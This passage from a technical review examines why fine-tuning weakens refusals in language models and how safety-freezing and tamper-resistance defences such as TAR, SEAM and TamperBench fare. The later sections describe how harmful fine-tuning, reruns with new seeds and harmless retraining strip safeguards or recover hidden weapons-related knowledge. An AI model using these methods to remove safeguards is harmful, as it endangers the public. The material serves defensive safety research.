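The average damage depends on the model's total sensitivity, not on how concentrated that sensitivity is. This inference is original to this reference. Suppose two models have a billion weights each. Refusals in one are sensitive to a single direction of strength 100, and refusals in the other are sensitive to a hundred directions of strength 1 each. The total sensitivity is 100 in both. The table shows what an update of size 0.1 does to them.

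| | One direction of strength 100 | A hundred directions of strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of a random update along sensitive directions | 1 billionth | 100 billionths |
| Average damage from a random update | Half a billionth | Half a billionth |
| Damage if the whole update lies along sensitive directions | 0.5 | 0.005 |

Concentration makes the damage from a random update less predictable. With one sensitive direction, half of all random updates do less than 46% of the average damage, and about one in 22 does more than four times the average. With a hundred directions, nearly all updates do damage within about 40% of the average. But four times an average of half a billionth is still negligible, so chance can't explain why 100 Alpaca examples removed most of a model's refusals.

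The last row of the table is more relevant to real training, which is not random. If an update does lie along the sensitive directions, the concentrated model suffers a hundred times as much damage. When the sensitive directions are equally strong, the general rule is

damage = ½ · η² · overlap · strength

where overlap is the share of the update's squared length that lies along them. Concentration increases the strength. It can therefore make accidents worse, but only if something gives ordinary training much more overlap than chance would.

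### How training could bend toward the sensitive directions

Springer and colleagues propose that training can start outside the sensitive directions and still end up in them. Their argument needs three conditions:

- **Low-rank sensitivity.** A few directions hold nearly all of the sensitivity, and each of them is strong.
- **Initial orthogonality.** At the start, training moves the weights almost entirely outside those directions.
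- **Curvature coupling.** As the weights move, the path that best reduces the loss on the new task turns toward the sensitive directions.

A hypothetical model with two weights shows how such a turn can happen. Weight x affects arithmetic and has no effect on refusals. Refusals are sensitive to weight y, with strength s. Both weights start at zero, and the loss on arithmetic is −x − c·x·y, where c is a constant. At first, changing y does nothing for arithmetic, so training moves only x. After a short time t, x has reached about t. Raising y now reduces the arithmetic loss too, at a rate of c·x, so training starts to move y, which reaches about c·t²/2. The damage to refusals is

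½ · s · y² = s · c² · t⁴ / 8

Doubling the training time makes y four times as large and the damage 16 times as large. If training had overlapped with the sensitive direction from the start, y would have grown in proportion to t, and doubling the time would have only quadrupled the damage. Fourth-power growth looks like a sudden failure because damage of 0.001 after 10 steps would become 0.016 after 20 and 0.256 after 40.

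In the general result, γ is how strongly the path bends into the sensitive directions, weighted by the square root of their strengths. In the two-weight model, γ is c·√s, so the damage is γ²t⁴/8. Springer and colleagues state that the damage grows as at least λγ²t⁴, up to a constant, where λ is the smallest of the strengths. This counts the strength twice, because γ already includes it, and the proof in their appendix gives γ²t⁴.

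The proof has a more serious gap. It subtracts an error that may be as large as some multiple of t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small (at t = 0.01, t³ is a hundred times t⁴). The proof therefore guarantees nothing at the start of training, and later the weights may have moved too far for its approximations to hold. A more careful argument might close the gap. As it stands, the proof doesn't justify Springer and colleagues' description of the damage as "structurally inevitable", though it describes a plausible way for harmless training to reach directions that it seemed to avoid.

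### Seven datasets and two small models

Springer and colleagues tested the first of the three conditions, then tested whether overlap predicts damage. They estimated the Fisher matrix for each part of the network from 100 safe answers and found that a few directions dominated in every part. They then fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, on seven datasets. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the models' answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5.

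| Training data | Qwen, all weights | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, all weights | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Summaries of dialogues | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| 100 school mathematics problems | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| 100 Alpaca examples chosen to weaken safety | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
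| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Harmful requests with compliant answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

Only fine-tuning on the dialogues, the random Alpaca examples or the mathematics problems represents an ordinary accident. Anyone who read the two advice datasets would find bad advice, although Springer and colleagues call them "seemingly benign".

For each finished model, they computed an overlap score, ΔᵀFΔ, where Δ is the change that training made to the weights and F is the Fisher matrix. The score is twice the damage that F predicts. When they trained all the weights, the two advice datasets scored about as high as the openly harmful one, and the three ordinary datasets scored much lower. The specially chosen Alpaca examples did a lot of harm, but their scores were not clearly different from those of the ordinary data.

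With LoRA, overlap scores did not clearly correlate with harm. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA adds new dominant directions to the weights, which makes a Fisher matrix measured before training a poor guide. They also write that all fine-tuning made the models more harmful, but Llama's harm score went from 1.11 to 1.10 after LoRA training on dialogues or mathematics. Many companies fine-tune with LoRA, so a theory that doesn't fit it misses many practical cases.

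These experiments support the idea that overlap does damage, but they are much weaker evidence about curvature. The score uses the total change at the end of training, so it can't distinguish an update that bent toward the sensitive directions from one that overlapped with them from the beginning. Measuring the bending itself would have required computing γ, which Springer and colleagues found too computationally demanding. The score also rises with the size of the update, so a dataset that moved the weights further would score higher even if the update's direction were no more dangerous.

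### Following the drift

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tracked the weights throughout training, not just at the start and end. They first trained a model on harmful answers and subtracted its original weights from the new ones to get "danger directions". They got a "safety direction" the same way, by training the model to prefer safe answers. Pushing the weights along a danger direction made the model less safe, and along the safety direction made it safer.

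They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless examples from Dolly. Throughout training, the weights moved further along the danger directions but barely moved along the safety direction. The safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 over the first 6 units of movement along the danger directions, then dropped below 1 even though that movement slowed.

The worst damage came late, which supports part of Springer and colleagues' account. But the drift was fastest at the beginning, whereas a path that started outside the dangerous directions and gradually bent toward them would have drifted slowly at first. This doesn't directly contradict their account, because the two groups defined their directions differently. Wang and colleagues interpret their results to mean that a model tolerates moderate drift and then fails once its weights leave a safe region.

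Some of the drift might be an effect of supervised fine-tuning itself, whatever the data contain. Wang and colleagues used this method, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers, both to produce the danger directions and to train on Dolly, but they used direct preference optimization to produce the safety direction. Ponkshe and colleagues' finding that harmful training shares many directions with mathematics makes this explanation more likely.

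If overlap causes the damage, choosing data with little overlap should prevent it. Guo and colleagues tested this with two published ways of ranking Alpaca examples by how far they pull the weights in harmful directions. Fine-tuning on the 100 lowest-ranked examples raised the attack success rate of Llama 3.1 8B to 52.7% with the first ranking and 66.7% with the second, compared with 76.2% for random examples. For a version of the model trained on 10,000 extra safety examples, the second ranking did worse than random selection, with an attack success rate of 70.6% compared with 63.4%.

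Avoiding overlap at the start of training helped, but not enough to keep a model safe. This could be because training turns toward sensitive directions later, or because the rankings measure overlap badly.

Guo and colleagues offer the most direct evidence that concentration matters. In their Fisher measurements, the strongest direction accounted for 49% of the sensitivity for refusals, but only 27% for answering science questions. Refusals were also more fragile. Fine-tuning a safety-trained Llama on 100 Alpaca examples raised its attack success rate from 0% to 59.6%, while the same fine-tuning lowered the accuracy of a version trained on the science questions from 90.9% to 77.4%. The two behaviours differ in many other ways and were measured on different scales, so this comparison can't show that concentration caused the difference in fragility.

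Another of their measurements counts against any simple prediction from the Fisher matrix. The extra 10,000 safety examples reduced the strongest sensitivities by a factor of about 100 in most layers, but the attack success rate after fine-tuning was still 59.6%, compared with 75.4% without the extra training. The protection should have been much greater if the initial sensitivities determined the damage. The Fisher matrix describes small movements of the weights, and these runs had evidently moved them too far for it to be a good guide.

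### Using concentration to protect safety

If refusals depend on a small part of the network, a developer may be able to protect that part while the rest learns the new task. Several methods use this idea. The table gives one result for each, or two where the method has a stronger version. The research groups used different tests and judges, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Method | Model and new task | Harmful answers after plain fine-tuning | Harmful answers with the method |
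|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing safety units and 6% of shared units | Llama 2 7B Chat, Alpaca | 16.1% | 7.2% |
| Freezing safety units and all shared units | Llama 2 7B Chat, Alpaca | 16.1% | 4.5% |
| RSN-Tune | Llama 2 7B Chat, mathematics | 41.0% | 26.0% |
| Safe LoRA | Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 6.9% | 3.2% |
| WSR-Tune | Llama 2 7B Chat, mathematics | 20.8% | 6.9% |

Li and Kim (2024) describe the first method in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*. They hypothesize that safety training teaches a capable model little more than to make a yes-or-no decision about whether to comply and to give a few stock refusals, and that a small number of units should be enough for this. They sorted the neurons and channels of Llama 2 7B Chat by how much each one's activity varied on safety prompts and on ordinary text. About 1.3% mattered only for safety. Removing them raised the average attack success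 rate from 10% to 66% but lowered average accuracy on standard tests only from 58.3% to 56.9%.

Li and Kim then froze these units during fine-tuning, along with some or all of the units that serve both safety and general ability. The partly frozen models did about as well as the others on ten standard tests, although Li and Kim trained them for twice as many passes to make the comparison fair. Llama 3 8B was harder to protect. Training on Dolly raised its rate of harmful answers from 3% to 37.2%, and even with the strongest version of the method the rate rose to 23.6%.

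"Freezing the safety units" is a misleading name for the stronger version, which also freezes the units that serve both safety and general ability. In Llama 2, Li and Kim classed 13.3% of units as useful only for general ability and 14.8% as redundant. About 71% serve both purposes, so the stronger version freezes nearly three-quarters of the network. Li and Kim argue that the benefit doesn't come just from training less of the model, because LoRA trains far fewer parameters and did more damage, with 25.2% of answers harmful after fine-tuning on Alpaca. But LoRA can still alter every entry of the matrices it adapts. Freezing the same number of randomly chosen units would be a better comparison.

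*Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attributes accidental loss of safety to neurons that serve both safety and general ability, because learning a new task changes them. Before the new training begins, its method, RSN-Tune, gives the model extra safety training that adjusts only the safety neurons that general ability does not rely on. Later fine-tuning should then mostly leave those neurons unchanged. For Mistral 7B, RSN-Tune reduced the average attack success rate after mathematics training from 79% to 41%.

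A later test was much less favourable. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* that RSN-Tune made almost no difference to Llama 2 7B Chat (20.7%, compared with 20.8% for plain fine-tuning) and did far worse on Llama 3.1 8B (55.3%, compared with 9.3%). One possible reason is that RSN-Tune adjusts at most 1% of the weights, so its models may have started the test with weaker safety training than the others.

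Safe LoRA adjusts a model's LoRA updates after fine-tuning. It subtracts a base model's weights from those of its safety-trained version and uses the difference to estimate which directions in the weights matter for safety. If a layer's update differs too much from its projection onto those directions, the method replaces the update with the projection. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, compared Safe LoRA with ordinary LoRA on four models and four tasks with checkable answers. On Llama 3.1 8B, it halved harmful answers after mathematics training and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. But after training on science questions, Qwen3-8B gave more harmful answers with Safe LoRA than without it (9.7% compared with 5.7%) and was less accurate (75.9% compared with 77.7%).

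### Changing the coordinates

Kim and colleagues introduced WSR-Tune, the newest of these methods, in 2026. They argue that freezing fails because a single weight may hold a little of the information that refusals need along with a lot of other information. Freezing the weight to protect refusals therefore also keeps fine-tuning from changing the rest.

Their solution is to describe the same weights in different coordinates. They run harmful requests and refusals through the model and record the inputs H that reach a weight matrix W. Singular value decomposition of HHᵀ gives a set of perpendicular input directions, U, ordered by how much of the activity they account for. The new coordinates are

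W̃ = W · U

This is a rotation, so the model's behavior is unchanged, but each number in W̃ now stands for a combination of weights that matters when the model processes a harmful request. Kim and colleagues score each number by the size of the safety loss's gradient, freeze the 10% with the highest scores, and train the rest on the new task.

The method worked fairly consistently. With it, Llama 2 13B Chat had an average attack success rate of 1.4% after mathematics training, compared with 10.0% after plain fine-tuning, and was also better at mathematics. The gains on Qwen and Gemma models were small because plain fine-tuning had done them little damage.

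It is less clear that the improvement comes from the new coordinates. In one comparison on Llama 2 7B, the attack success rate was 34.0% when 10% of the original weights were frozen and 14.7% when 10% of the new coordinates were frozen. But in Kim and colleagues' ablation, which added one part of the method at a time, freezing important weights in the original coordinates had already reduced the rate from 20.8% to 9.2%. Changing the coordinates reduced it only to 6.9%, and lowered accuracy in mathematics by 1.4 percentage points.

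Surprisingly, freezing 1% of the new coordinates worked as well as freezing 10%. This could mean that refusals depend mostly on a tiny set of coordinates, or that the rotation helps for another reason. Kim and colleagues trained with AdamW, a common algorithm that adjusts the step size separately for each coordinate, so changing the coordinates alters the path of training even if nothing is frozen. A run with the new coordinates and nothing frozen would settle the question, but the ablation doesn't include one.

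Kim and colleagues also measured how well their method separates safety from the new task. In the original coordinates, the frozen 10% covered 32% of the model's activity on safety examples and 29% of its activity on mathematics. In the new coordinates, it covered 53% and 36%. The separation improved, but even in coordinates designed to separate the two, much of what the model uses for safety is also useful for mathematics.

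### Why freezing can work here

Wei and colleagues froze far more of Llama 2's weights than the safety-critical ones, but fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples still removed most of its refusals. The newer experiments also used harmless training data, so an attacker looking for a way around the frozen weights does not explain the difference in results.

A likelier explanation is how each group chose which weights to freeze. Wei and colleagues scored each weight by multiplying it by its gradient, which gives low scores to weights near zero, even though changing them could open a new route around the refusals. Kim and colleagues used the gradient alone, which estimates the damage from changing a weight. In the nine-weight toy model, the gradient would rank the zero weight that later changed and defeated the refusal as highly as the weight of 4 that triggered the refusal, and freezing both would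 have blocked that route. This fits the ablation, in which most of the benefit appeared before the change of coordinates, though nobody seems to have compared the two scores directly.

Li and Kim used neither score. They froze whole units, and in the stronger version they froze most of the network. Fine-tuning can't change how a frozen unit responds to its inputs, but if only scattered weights are frozen, it can still change the weights around them.

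The newer methods also had less damage to prevent. Plain fine-tuning ended nearly all refusals in Wei and colleagues' test with 100 examples, but in Li and Kim's test on the same model, it produced harmful answers to only 16.1% of requests. Freezing may slow the loss of safety without stopping it, which would be enough for a short, gentle training run but not for a harsher one. This is consistent with the results on Llama 3, where training on Dolly did more damage and freezing prevented less than half of it.

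### What counts as an accident

Accidental safety loss is harder to measure than a deliberate attack. An attacker will choose whatever settings make the model comply with harmful requests, while a developer wants a model that does its job and will discard one that doesn't. Experiments on accidental loss should therefore measure the models that a developer would keep.

When Guo and colleagues trained all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 Alpaca examples, the attack success rate rose to 71.2%, but the model's score on the MMLU exam fell from 68.6 to 28.0. Guessing would score about 25, so nobody would deploy this model. Training all the weights on only 100 examples still lowered the score by more than 13 points. With LoRA, training on 100 examples slightly reduced the attack success rate, to 2.4%, and barely changed the exam score. LoRA on 5,000 examples was more worrying, because it raised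 the attack success rate to 44.8% but left the exam score at 65.3. That model would seem fine to a developer who tested only its abilities.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that safety results should be read alongside capability results. They fine-tuned four models with LoRA on five datasets, using several settings, and tested each model after each of five passes over the data. Harmful answers usually increased during the first pass or two and then declined. Accuracy on the new task kept improving, so most developers would choose the last version. After the last pass, the two 8-billion-weight models were on average about as safe as at the start. An experimenter who stopped after one pass would therefore report much more loss of safety than a developer who trained to the end would see.

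Their work also shows how a loss of ability can look like a loss of safety. Qwen3-4B, trained on multiple-choice science questions, learned to answer with a single letter and often answered harmful requests the same way. Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, marked many of these letters as unsafe. With ordinary LoRA, 48.7% of the model's answers counted as harmful, compared with 5.8% with Safe LoRA. Much of that apparent gain in safety probably came from the model answering in whole sentences again.

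The choice of test can determine whether a model seems safer or less safe after fine-tuning. After training on mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B was safer than the original model on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that changing only the randomness with which a model picks its words can substantially change its measured safety.

Chance during training also adds uncertainty. A random seed fixes the order of the examples and other arbitrary choices, and two runs that differ only in their seed can end up with different levels of safety. Kim and colleagues used a single seed, and Guo and colleagues averaged over two. When Kim and colleagues tested how much to freeze, the attack success rate was 5.6% with 20% frozen, 8.1% with 30% and 5.3% with 40%. There is no obvious reason for 30% to be the worst, so variation of two or three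 points may be noise. The gain from changing coordinates in their ablation was about that size, at 2.3 points.

### Overlap predicts more than concentration does

Overlap predicts accidental loss better than concentration does. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned the same Llama model on seven datasets, so safety was equally concentrated at the start of each run. After they had trained all the model's weights, its harmfulness ranged from 1.38 for mathematics to 4.51 for openly harmful data. Concentration in the original model can't explain any of that variation, whereas overlap scores explained a good deal of it.

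Concentration might help explain why some models are more fragile than others. Fine-tuning on the same mathematics problems raised Qwen's harmfulness from 1.24 to 3.42 and Llama's only from 1.11 to 1.38. But these models differ in size and original training, and Springer and colleagues trained Qwen with steps twice as large. Isolating the effect of concentration would require varying it while keeping the model's total sensitivity and the new training the same, which nobody appears to have done. The formula for damage suggests that concentration would matter most for tasks that overlap heavily with safety and hardly at all for the rest.

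Even so, overlap is not yet a reliable warning sign. It did not identify the specially chosen Alpaca examples, it did not clearly track harm under LoRA, and training on data selected for low conflict still eliminated half of a model's refusals. Developers who use overlap to approve a dataset therefore still need to test the finished model. If the test finds damage, a few safety examples may be enough to repair it. Guo and colleagues brought attack success back to 0% with ten safety examples after training on 100 Alpaca examples, and with 50 after training on 5,000.

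## How tamper-resistant training works and how well it holds

Tamper-resistant training tries to build protection against deliberate changes into a model's weights before release. For an open-weight model, any such protection has to be in the weights by then, because the developer can't repair other people's copies. A developer who damages a model's refusals by accident can still test the model and repair it.

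Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, call a safeguard tamper-resistant if the model still scores well on safety after a broad range of strong attacks on its weights. The safeguard may be a tendency to refuse harmful requests or a lack of dangerous knowledge. They assume the attacker has the weights but limited compute, enough for 500 steps of fine-tuning, for example, but not for a large fraction of pretraining. The model must also stay useful, because otherwise overwriting its weights with noise would count as a tamper-resistant safeguard.

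Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, add a condition on the attacker's result, which is that it must keep most of the model's ability. With both ideas, the quantity to measure for released weights θ is

worst-case harm = max over changes a in A of harm(a(θ)), counting only results that keep at least 90% of θ's ability

The set A contains the changes considered, each limited to a certain number of training steps. A claim of tamper resistance means little unless it specifies the changes in A, the step limit, and how much ability the model lost because of the defence.

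Researchers usually report how many training steps a safeguard withstands, according to *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. A step is one adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a batch of examples, so 500 steps with 32 examples each would use 16,000 examples. The number of steps is a poor guide to how much time and money an attacker needs. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

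Tamper resistance is separate from resistance to jailbreak prompts, which don't change the weights. Tamirisa and colleagues exclude such prompts from their threat model. Tamper resistance is also much stronger than the ability to survive harmless fine-tuning. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes surviving harmless fine-tuning as average-case safety and tamper resistance as worst-case security. It compares a well-defined security claim to a safe's rating, which may certify that an expert with common burglary tools will need more than 15 minutes to open the safe.

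### TAR: rehearsing the attack

Tamirisa and colleagues' method is called TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. It starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard and repeats the following cycle, 750 times in their main experiments:

1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy as an attacker would, for 64 steps.
2. Measure the harm left in the copy and calculate which small change to its weights would reduce it.
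3. Apply that change to the original model, together with one that preserves its ordinary abilities.
4. Discard the copy.

In symbols, TAR looks for weights θ that minimise

λ₁ · average over simulated attacks of H(attack(θ)) + λ₂ · R(θ)

H is the harm left after an attack, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two goals. R combines the model's ordinary prediction error on harmless text with a penalty for changing its activations on that text. Calculating exactly how each original weight affects H would require tracing its influence through all 64 attack steps. TAR instead treats the attack as a fixed shift of the weights, and so assumes that a change that would help the attacked copy would also help the original.

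The choice of H matters a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried to maximize the attacker's training loss, the model learned to make it spike for the first few steps, after which the attacker recovered. Entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, worked better. Rewarding high entropy after the attack eventually kept the attacker's loss high throughout the simulated run.

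TAR was tested mainly on weapons-related knowledge. WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions, covers expert knowledge close to what a weapon-maker would need but leaves out the dangerous details. Guessing scores 25%. The table shows average accuracy on Llama 3 8B after up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, with RMU, an earlier method for removing knowledge, for comparison. The last column shows how much TAR reduced accuracy on the other subjects of the MMLU exam.

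| Subject | No defence | RMU, after attacks | TAR, after attacks | Other subjects, without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 64.9% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 46.0% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 42.2% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

TAR did far better than RMU on average, but the averages are hard to interpret because an attacker needs only one attack to work. TAR's biology average of 35.2% is about what would result if six or seven of the 26 attacks raised accuracy to 65% and the rest left it at chance. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR was less reliable against methods such as LoRA and some step sizes not used in training.

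TAR did much less to protect refusals. After attacks, the TAR model complied with 63.9% of harmful requests, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training. Its conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

### SEAM: making harmful training backfire

*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) takes a different approach, called SEAM. An attacker can still train a SEAM model on harmful answers, but doing so should ruin the model.

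Let g_h be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and g_u the gradient of the loss on useful ones. Training moves the weights against a gradient, so one small harmful step of size η changes the useful loss by about

−η · (g_h · g_u) = −η · ‖g_h‖ · ‖g_u‖ · cos(g_h, g_u)

If the cosine is positive, learning to give harmful answers also improves the useful ones. If it is negative, the useful loss goes up. With gradients of length 1 and 2, a cosine of −0.5 and a step of 0.1, it rises by 0.1. SEAM therefore trains the model to make the cosine as low as possible. Its full objective is to minimise

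U + α · S + β · cos(g_h, g_u)

U falls as the model gets worse at producing harmful answers, so an attacker must train longer. S is the loss on refusals, which keeps the model stable and safe in normal use. Lowering the cosine directly would need second derivatives for billions of weights, so SEAM estimates them by comparing gradients at slightly different weights.

On Llama 2 7B, SEAM had little effect on ordinary use. Average accuracy on four standard tests was 50.8%, compared with 51.6% for the original model, and people could still fine-tune the model for harmless tasks about as well as before. In one experiment, Wang, Zhu and Wang used seven categories of harm to build the defence and attacked the model with the others. Under the strongest attack, the undefended model's harmfulness score reached 77.5%, while the SEAM model's fell to zero and its accuracy on the standard tests dropped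 to 26.6%.

The weakest attack in that experiment was more successful, raising the SEAM model's harmfulness to 11.7% and leaving its accuracy at 49.7%. Wang, Zhu and Wang elsewhere count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10% while its accuracy stays above 30%. By that rule the attack worked, though the undefended model's harmfulness reached 27.1%.

SEAM also has a geometric weakness, because some change to the weights improves both tasks unless their gradients point in exactly opposite directions. Wang, Zhu and Wang found that SEAM withstood a few attacks designed with the defence in mind, but they leave to future work attacks that seek a specific harmful ability while preserving the model's other abilities.

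Neither method's main experiments measured how many weights refusals depend on. Wang, Zhu and Wang plotted the gradients for one weight matrix in a middle layer. In the original model, the gradients from harmful and useful training overlapped, much as Ponkshe and colleagues found for harmful and mathematical training. SEAM pushed them apart, but we can't tell from the plot whether it made refusals depend on more weights or fewer.

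### What happened when others repeated the tests

Qi, Wei and colleagues reran the published attacks on TAR and on RepNoise, a defence that pushes a model's internal representations of harmful answers toward random noise. For TAR, they used the official model and code and ran three attacks five times each, changing only the random seed. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed and that the third raised accuracy on the biology questions to about 45%. The best rerun of each attack scored above 60%, close to the model's score before TAR.

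RepNoise also failed in some runs when the researchers shuffled the training examples, which the original code had not done. Switching to widely used training software made attacks on both defences more reliable, and neither change required a new kind of attack.

The most revealing experiments trained the models on data without the forbidden material. Training the TAR model on text whose content it was meant to retain restored much of its accuracy on the weapons-related biology questions. Training the RepNoise model on just 100 harmless examples restored much of its ability to answer harmful requests. Training can't teach a model facts that are absent from the data, so the models must still have contained the knowledge. An early TAR model scored above 45% on the biology questions without any further training when the researchers put them in its usual chat format.

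Later work has reached similar conclusions to these early results. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, May 2026) found both TAR and SEAM vulnerable to simpler changes that neither defence had been trained against. A defence that only hides knowledge leaves it in the model, and the developer can't anticipate every way to recover it. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that resistance to harmful fine-tuning is therefore only part of tamper resistance. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) proposes instead keeping the knowledge out of the model by filtering the pretraining data.

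### TamperBench

Until 2026, defences were hard to compare because each research group chose its own attacks and its own tests of safety and ability. The groups also tended to attack their own defences too weakly. Casper and colleagues report that papers often claimed resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples or fine-tuning steps, but in other researchers' tests the best methods withstood only several hundred steps.

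Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to test models and defences in the same way. They started with 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, ranging from 0.6 billion to 8 billion weights. Five were versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct that other researchers had defended and released. They used nine kinds of tampering: two forms of harmless fine-tuning, six forms of harmful fine-tuning, and one that alters the model's internal representations while it runs.

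For each model and each kind of tampering, Hossain and colleagues used an automated search to try 40 combinations of settings. They then selected the most harmful result among those that kept at least 90% of the model's original score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. They graded harmfulness from 0 to 1 on Souly and colleagues' scale, which gives vacuous answers low scores.

The limit on lost ability mattered because, without it, the search could make Qwen3-8B look very harmful while its exam score fell from 59% to 18%. Such a model complies readily but may be too damaged to be useful.

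In all 21 models, at least one kind of tampering raised harmfulness above 0.74 while staying within the limit on lost ability. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached between 0.86 and 0.90. Larger models did no better in a smaller set of tests, and Llama 3 70B reached 0.93 after LoRA training on 64 harmful examples.

Of the five released defences, TAR reduced worst-case harmfulness the most, by 0.12. But it made the model much less capable even before any tampering. The TAR model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Answers in the wrong format accounted for 0.08 of that loss, and wrong answers for the rest. A defence called CRL preserved ability and lowered average harmfulness after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but it made almost no difference against malicious tampering.

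Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves, each to three models with 8 billion weights. The table gives average harmfulness after malicious tampering.

| Defence | Harmfulness after tampering | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune, SDD | Within 0.04 of no defence on Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B | Varied |
| CTRL, T-Vaccine | Still at least 0.70 on the Llama models | MMLU-Pro fell from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09 on the Llama models |
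| TAR | 0.79 instead of 0.85 on Llama 3 8B Instruct, no effect on the other two models | Large loss in the released version |

RSN-Tune gives extra safety training to a small set of safety neurons, so it is the closest thing in TamperBench to a test of concentration. Its models were about as easy to tamper with as undefended ones. But the undefended models already scored close to the worst possible, so we can learn little from this result about whether concentration makes tampering easier.

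Some defences helped against a weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and harmful material in only 2% of the data. After Hossain and colleagues tuned the defences' settings against this attack, Booster cut harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, and a version of TAR cut it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama 3 8B Instruct. The same defences failed against the full attack, where harmfulness was at least 0.82. They might therefore be useful when a few harmful examples slip into a customer's dataset, but they offer little protection once someone has the weights.

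TamperBench tested only whether models keep refusing, so its results don't apply to models that never learned dangerous material.

### A limit on slowing the attacker down

Most of these defences try to make harmful training slow or unstable. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, ask how far that strategy can go. They start from a standard guarantee for gradient descent, which says that the number of steps needed is at most about

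(L · d / ε)²

Here d is the distance from the released weights to the weights the attacker wants, ε is how close to a flat point of the loss the attacker needs to get, and L measures how sharply the loss can curve. Large steps overshoot where the loss curves sharply, so training has to take small ones. Doubling L quadruples the number of steps in the guarantee.

A defender can't easily increase d, because useful models are already close to weights that perform many other tasks. The remaining option is to raise L, which Rosati and colleagues do without changing the model's answers. They greatly enlarge the strongest few directions in a handful of weight matrices and compensate elsewhere in the network. When the enlargement was big enough, fine-tuning broke the resulting models at every step size tested. The enlargement itself moved scores on standard tests by at most about one percentage point.

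They then prove that an attacker who knows enough can restore fast training despite this kind of protection, using resources that grow only linearly with the size of the model. If the defender has raised the largest of these strengths to M, an attacker who trains a model k times as large can reduce it to the kth root of M. A value of a million falls to 1,000 in a model twice the size and to 100 in one three times the size. Under standard assumptions about the network, the theorem covers a broad class of methods that work by slowing training.

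Even if nobody removed the protection, it would hinder honest users, because it slows all training, not just harmful training. A law firm, for example, could no longer fine-tune the model on its contracts. Rosati and colleagues still think such methods are useful for preventing accidental misuse, where nobody is trying to get around them.

In their retest of older defences, they trained models on weapons-related biology until the models answered 60% of the WMDP questions correctly. At four of five step sizes, the TAR model needed 66 to 126 steps, compared with 10 to 30 for an ordinary Llama model. At the smallest step size, it had not reached 60% after 510 steps, but an attacker can choose a larger one. The comparison is rough because the ordinary model started from a higher score, but TAR did slow the training by a factor of about three to seven, which is still far too little to stop anyone.

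### Would spreading safety out make a model tamper-resistant?

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko's training method showed that spreading safety over more weights clearly helps against deletion. Deletion is one form of tampering, so a fully tamper-resistant model would have to withstand it. It is less clear that the same training would make a model harder to fine-tune.

Spreading a model's refusals across more directions in weight space might make them harder to remove. Suppose the refusals are equally sensitive to N directions, and their total sensitivity stays the same as N grows. The damage from an update is proportional to the square of its length and to the sensitivity to each direction, which falls as 1/N. An update that lies entirely along these directions must then be √N times as long to do the same damage. Qi, Zeng and colleagues needed only five training steps to undo much of Llama 2's safety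 training. If steps stayed the same size, spreading the sensitivity from one direction to a hundred would raise that to 50, and reaching 500 would take 10,000 directions. This calculation is original to this report and probably overstates the protection, since an attacker can also take larger steps. For the same reason, Rosati and colleagues doubt that flattening the loss alone would protect a model.

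Spreading safety over more weights could also make fine-tuning easier. In the toy model with nine weights, lowering the weight of 4 that triggers refusals by slightly more than 1 is enough to stop them. If four weights of 1 replace it, deleting any one of them doesn't stop the refusals. But training adjusts all four at once, so each has to fall by only slightly more than 0.25. The length of that update is about √(4 × 0.25²) = 0.5, half the length needed with the single weight, so the model is more sensitive to lowering the four weights together.

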